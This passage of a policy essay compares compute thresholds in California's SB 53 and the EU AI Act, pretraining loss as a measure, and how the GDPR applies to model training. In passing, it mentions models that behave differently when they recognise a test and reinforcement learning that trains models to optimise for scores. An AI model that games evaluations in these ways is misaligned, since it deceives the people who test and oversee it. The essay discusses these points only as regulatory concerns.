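| 1 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At this rate, a model as capable as one that just reaches California's threshold can be trained with less computing than the EU's threshold about 15 months later. The sixfold figure is an estimate and could be well off, but the problem would remain at a slower rate. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, a capability that first took 10^25 operations would take 1.1 × 10^24 after two years.

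The cost of training falls too. Suppose that training a model at the EU's threshold costs €36 million. At the sixfold rate, training a model with the same capability costs €1 million two years later, even if chips get no cheaper. Many more organisations could then afford to train such a model, and none of them would cross the threshold by doing so.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the law. If legislators want to watch whichever models are most advanced, they can ignore older capabilities that have become cheap. But a model that could help someone produce a pathogen in 2026 will be just as useful to them in 2028, when it is no longer near the frontier. Society may have better defences by then, such as screening of DNA orders, but a fixed threshold cannot account for whether it does.

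The threshold can also become too inclusive, because ordinary companies may train unremarkable models with more than 10^25 operations as computing gets cheaper. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on these grounds in October 2026 to a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted using the 10^25 figure. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks later said that the leading models take about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

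A revenue threshold like California's would address much of the concern about start-ups. But it would also exempt a well-funded new company with a dangerous model and no sales, so it is a poor substitute for assessing what a model can do.

### Claude models below California's line

Sacks's figure of 10^27 fits at least one leading developer poorly. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

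Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote the same day that some models were far below that number and that better algorithms accounted for much of the recent progress. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 summarises his post in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. OpenAI's GPT-5 had already used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. On the earlier trend, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations.

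Whether most of the 2026 Claude models are outside SB 53 depends on what Anthropic counted. Under the statute, in AGORA's copy, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, which trains the model on scored attempts at tasks, then releases it at 9 × 10^25, below the threshold. If the developer uses another 2 × 10^25 on an upgrade, the new version reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and is a frontier model, although no single stage of training reached the threshold.

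Most of Anthropic's 2026 models are outside California's definition if the company's figure includes every stage of training, but some of them could be inside it if the figure covers only pretraining. The summaries of both posts refer to training compute without specifying a stage, which suggests the total but does not confirm it.

The EU counts more computation than California does. The AI Act's preamble includes computation used to generate synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes for training another. SB 53 doesn't mention this. If a developer spends 3 × 10^25 operations generating text and 8 × 10^25 training a new model on it, the EU total is 1.1 × 10^26, while the Californian total is arguably only 8 × 10^25. The Californian threshold is therefore easier to avoid than one would expect from the tenfold difference between the two thresholds.

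Anthropic would still be a frontier developer under SB 53 if it had trained even one model above the threshold. But the duties to publish a transparency report and to report critical incidents apply only to frontier models. A developer is "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving its other models. Anthropic already publishes long safety reports on its models, so this gap matters more for developers that wouldn't report voluntarily.

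McCandlish said the Hugging Face intrusion fell outside regulation because the rules relied on the 10^26 threshold. In California, the threshold can be only part of the reason. SB 53's incident rule mostly requires a death or an injury, and the intrusion caused neither, so a lower threshold alone would probably not have made OpenAI report it to the state.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed a computing threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible than a rule aimed at competitors, though a rich company can bear new duties more easily than a start-up can. He also supports looking at what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

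### Changing the number

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law. The AI Act requires it to do so when necessary and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. The Commission makes the change by adopting a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation. The European Parliament and the governments in the Council then have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. In the meantime, the Commission can designate individual models below the threshold, using criteria such as test results, the size and quality of the training data, and the number of users.

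California's number is harder to change. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Legislators removed this power to address opponents' concerns, according to analysts for the California State Assembly. They also dropped models below the computing threshold from the bill. In place of the attorney general's power, the law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions. Only a new statute can put its advice into effect.

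If the department recommends a lower threshold in January 2027 and the legislature passes it that autumn, it could take effect in January 2028. By then, at the sixfold rate, a given capability would require a sixth of the computation it required when the department made its recommendation. The legislature could act faster in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that legislators can propose new bills from 7 December 2026. One recommendation before them is that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which a threshold for single training runs does not measure.

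Technical change may be accelerating. The nonprofit evaluator METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A yearly review that seemed frequent in 2025 could therefore be too slow by 2028.

Keeping elected legislators in charge of the definition stops a regulator from extending its own power to companies that nobody meant to include. But it also makes California slow to update the definition when the technology is changing fast. SB 53 also tells the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know in advance whether it will be covered. Training compute gives developers better advance notice than any test of capability, but it is hard for outsiders to verify because developers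 usually keep their figures secret.

### Loss as a substitute for compute

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A lower loss means a better model. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits and pass each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike compute, loss reflects better algorithms. For this reason, a METR staff member, writing in a personal capacity, called it much better than compute alone, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

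Kaplan welcomed the idea but objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives the figures he used, in which a higher score on the capability index means a more capable model:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

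A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure once a limit depended on it, or rely even more on reinforcement learning, which can train models to optimize for scores. He would combine tests of finished models with other checks, including independent auditors working inside the companies and a delay before a developer uses a new model to build the next one.

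Tests of finished models would have ranked these four correctly, but a developer can't use them to find out before training a model whether the law will apply to it. The most practical approach is probably to use a low computing threshold to identify which models to examine, and then to test what those models can do. The AI Act, unlike SB 53, comes close to this because the Commission can add individual models to the law's coverage or remove them from it.

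### Principles from 1980

In 1980 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted privacy guidelines. Under them, organisations should limit the personal data they collect, state why they collect it, keep it accurate and secure, and let people see and challenge what is held about them. The EU made similar principles binding in its 1995 Data Protection Directive, and Article 5 of the GDPR still contains them.

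The principle of security applies easily to smartphones, which few legislators in 1980 could have imagined. The GDPR requires protection appropriate to the risk, so the standard can rise without an amendment to the law. A locked cabinet may have been enough for a doctor's records in 1980, while a clinic with an online booking system now needs encryption and careful control of passwords.

Schuett and colleagues argue that specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. General principles, they say, adapt better but cost more to enforce. For frontier AI, they recommend starting mostly with principles, closely supervising how developers apply them, and making the requirements more specific over time. This advice assumes that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty, which is much more plausible for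 OpenAI than for a small firm trying to understand the GDPR.

The GDPR and frontier laws differ less than the computing thresholds suggest. The thresholds only determine which models the strictest duties cover, and a duty to "assess and reduce systemic risks" is at least as general as the GDPR's duty to keep data secure. The GDPR avoids one way in which frontier laws become outdated, because its scope, personal data, does not shrink when algorithms improve. But model training has made some of the GDPR's principles very hard to apply.

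### Where model training strains the GDPR

Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect data for specified purposes and not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. Suppose someone described an illness on a public forum in 2012 to get advice from other patients. Fourteen years later, a developer copies the post to train a model that writes software, drafts letters and answers medical questions. The patient had none of these uses in mind. The developer can't list every purpose either, because people will use the model for tasks the developer has not thought of.

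France's data protection authority, the CNIL, accepts a description of the type of system and its foreseeable abilities as a "specified" purpose for using personal data. This is a sensible adaptation, but it interprets "specified" very loosely. A bank would break the law if it told customers it would use their data for whatever its computers might be able to do.

Data minimisation is the rule against using more personal data than necessary. A language model learns from trillions of word fragments, and nobody can say whether it needed one particular post. Leaving out any one person's data would make almost no difference to the model, although it could be much worse with no personal data at all. The CNIL says minimisation allows very large datasets, as long as developers select and clean the data to avoid using personal details unnecessarily. Developers can still apply the principle by, for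 example, removing phone numbers and skipping websites full of sensitive information.

The right to erasure is the GDPR right that is hardest to reconcile with how models work. A shop can delete a customer's row from its database, but a model has no such row because training spreads information from the data over billions of numbers. If a developer deletes a patient's post from its training files, the existing model may still reproduce part of it. Retraining without the post would solve the problem, but no developer can do that for every request if a training run costs €50 million and takes three months. Researchers are working on ways to remove selected information from a trained model, but verifying that nothing remains is difficult.

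Developers often filter the model's answers. A filter can stop a chatbot from revealing someone's address, which may be all the person wants. But the filter does not remove the information from the model, and it is useless if outsiders can run a copy of the model without it.

### Opinion 28/2024

The European Data Protection Board tried to adapt the law to these problems in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at Ireland's request. The board first considered whether a trained model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority had argued in July 2024 that a large language model does not, because it stores only numerical relationships between word fragments. On that view, a person could ask for changes to a chatbot's answers but not to the model behind them.

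The board rejected a general exemption. It held that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if extracting a person's data from the model and obtaining that data through ordinary questions are both very unlikely. Authorities have to consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. If researchers find a new way to extract training text, a model that seemed anonymous in 2025 might no longer qualify in 2027. The test therefore keeps up with the technology, but developers can't assume that a model that passes once will keep passing.

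Developers also wanted to know whether they could train on people's data without consent. The board said they could sometimes rely on legitimate interest, if they pass three tests:

1. The developer must have a lawful and clearly defined interest, such as building a chatbot to assist users.
2. The training must be necessary, with no less intrusive way of achieving the same aim.
3. People's own interests must not outweigh the developer's.

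The last test depends partly on what people could reasonably expect. Someone who writes a public blog has more reason to expect strangers to copy it than a teenager has to expect them to copy a photo posted by a friend. A developer can improve its chances of passing the test by removing names, respecting website owners' requests not to copy their sites, or waiting between collecting data and training on it so that people have time to object.

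If a developer trained a model unlawfully, an authority can fine the developer or order it to delete part of the training data. In serious cases, the authority can order it to delete the whole dataset or even the model. But if the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the earlier breach does not by itself make later use of the model unlawful. Another company that uses the model should check, to an appropriate degree, how the developer trained it.

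The opinion gives developers a workable approach, and at least one court has accepted a similar one. In May 2025 a higher regional court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public posts, finding after a preliminary examination that the company could rely on legitimate interest. The principles were flexible enough for the court to reach this finding without an amendment.

But the answer is incomplete, because the board deliberately left out sensitive data and the question of whether a new use of data is compatible with its original purpose. Those are two of the most important questions about the patient's forum post, which is health data written for another purpose. The opinion also came more than two years after ChatGPT's launch and 21 months after Italy's emergency ban. Erasing data from a trained model is still more a technical compromise than settled law.

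The GDPR's principles have lasted better than critics might expect, because regulators could apply them to ChatGPT at once. But regulators could not quickly tell developers how to comply. A computing threshold has the opposite weakness, since it remains clear even after it has stopped picking out the right models.

### ChatGPT and the drafting of the AI Act

Critics of the AI Act often say that ChatGPT made the original draft outdated. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and required little of chatbots beyond telling people that they were talking to a machine. It did not provide for a single model that could both screen job applicants and write computer viruses.

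Wolff and colleagues describe how quickly opinion changed after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Early in 2023 Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members of the European Parliament leading work on the law, said that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth. In February he and his co-rapporteur reportedly wanted to class systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. The Parliament dropped that idea before its vote in June but adopted other changes aimed at such models. In November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the underlying models, arguing that the law should regulate uses rather than technology, but the December compromise included such rules.

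Wolff and colleagues think this shows how unsettled regulators' understanding of the risks was. They also feared that excitement about one product would lead to hasty and burdensome rules.

Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, argues that the familiar story leaves out earlier events. The Future of Life Institute, his employer and a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, warned about the gap in August 2021. That November, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, suggested treating general-purpose AI separately. France took up the idea in 2022, and by the end of that year the member states had agreed that makers of such systems should have some obligations. In Uuk's account, ChatGPT made an acknowledged problem "politically impossible to ignore".

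Uuk is right about the order of events. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release and after months of negotiation, so the chatbot can't have been the reason for it. But the Council left most of the details to the Commission, and Tudorache's remark shows that even a lead negotiator did not yet expect a substantial chapter on the subject. The stricter duties for the most capable models came after ChatGPT. Uuk's institute campaigned for such rules, which gives him a reason to present the result as a success.

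The EU was also somewhat lucky in its timing, because ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act. If OpenAI had released it in late 2024, a few months after the Act entered into force, the new law would have had no chapter on general-purpose models and the EU would have had to amend it.

Uuk's stronger point is that legislators then wrote the main duties into the Act and left the detail to the Code of Practice, which nearly a thousand stakeholders helped to draft. If evaluators discover that models behave differently when they recognise a test, the Code can be revised to include better tests without a vote in Parliament. Uuk accepts that critics have reason to ask whether so much can depend on a voluntary document.

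Revising the Code can change how developers meet their duties, but it cannot create duties that the Act lacks. If the Act doesn't apply to a research model that a company never releases, no revision of the Code can make it apply. The EU could fix a poor testing method in the Code within months, but it would need a new law to close a gap in the Act's definitions.

The GDPR similarly separates the law from its interpretation. The board's opinions play much the same role as the Code, and they too cannot change the text. Replacing the text took far longer. The Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012, and it took effect more than six years later, in May 2018.

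### Both laws reopened

The EU has already amended the AI Act through the AI Omnibus, which became law in July 2026. It delayed the rules on high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the package also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content showing people without their consent.

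The delays are weak evidence that the frontier rules have become outdated. The delayed rules are in the chapter on particular uses, where the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were late. The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2026. The new ban also shows that the EU can respond fairly quickly. The Commission opened an investigation into manipulated sexual images from X's Grok tool in January 2026, and the ban applied before the end of the year.

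But companies find it hard to plan for a law that changes before it applies. A maker of recruitment software that spent 2025 preparing for the August 2026 deadline has already paid for work its competitors can now postpone. The next time the EU sets a deadline, more companies may wait to see whether it holds before they prepare.

The GDPR amendments have moved more slowly than the AI Omnibus. The Commission proposed both on the same day in November 2025, in separate bills, but the GDPR amendments have not yet been adopted. Several would directly change the law on model training. One would state that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest, subject to safeguards and an unconditional right to object. Another would allow small amounts of sensitive data to remain in a training set if the developer had tried to keep them out and removing them would take disproportionate effort.

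The Commission also proposed to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for an organisation that has no realistic means of identifying anyone from it. For example, if a developer received a coded dataset and only a hospital held the key, the developer could fall outside the GDPR for that data, while the hospital would still be covered. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged legislators to reject this change because they thought it would significantly weaken protection.

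The provision on legitimate interest would mostly write the board's 2024 opinion into the law. It would give developers more certainty but make a technology-neutral law less neutral by adding a rule for one technology. The exemption for sensitive data goes further, since it concerns a problem that the board left out and the existing principles handle badly. After more than seven years in force, the GDPR needs specific rules for AI in at least some places. The AI Act's most specific rule, its computing threshold, depends on officials' willingness to consider factors other than the amount of computing used.
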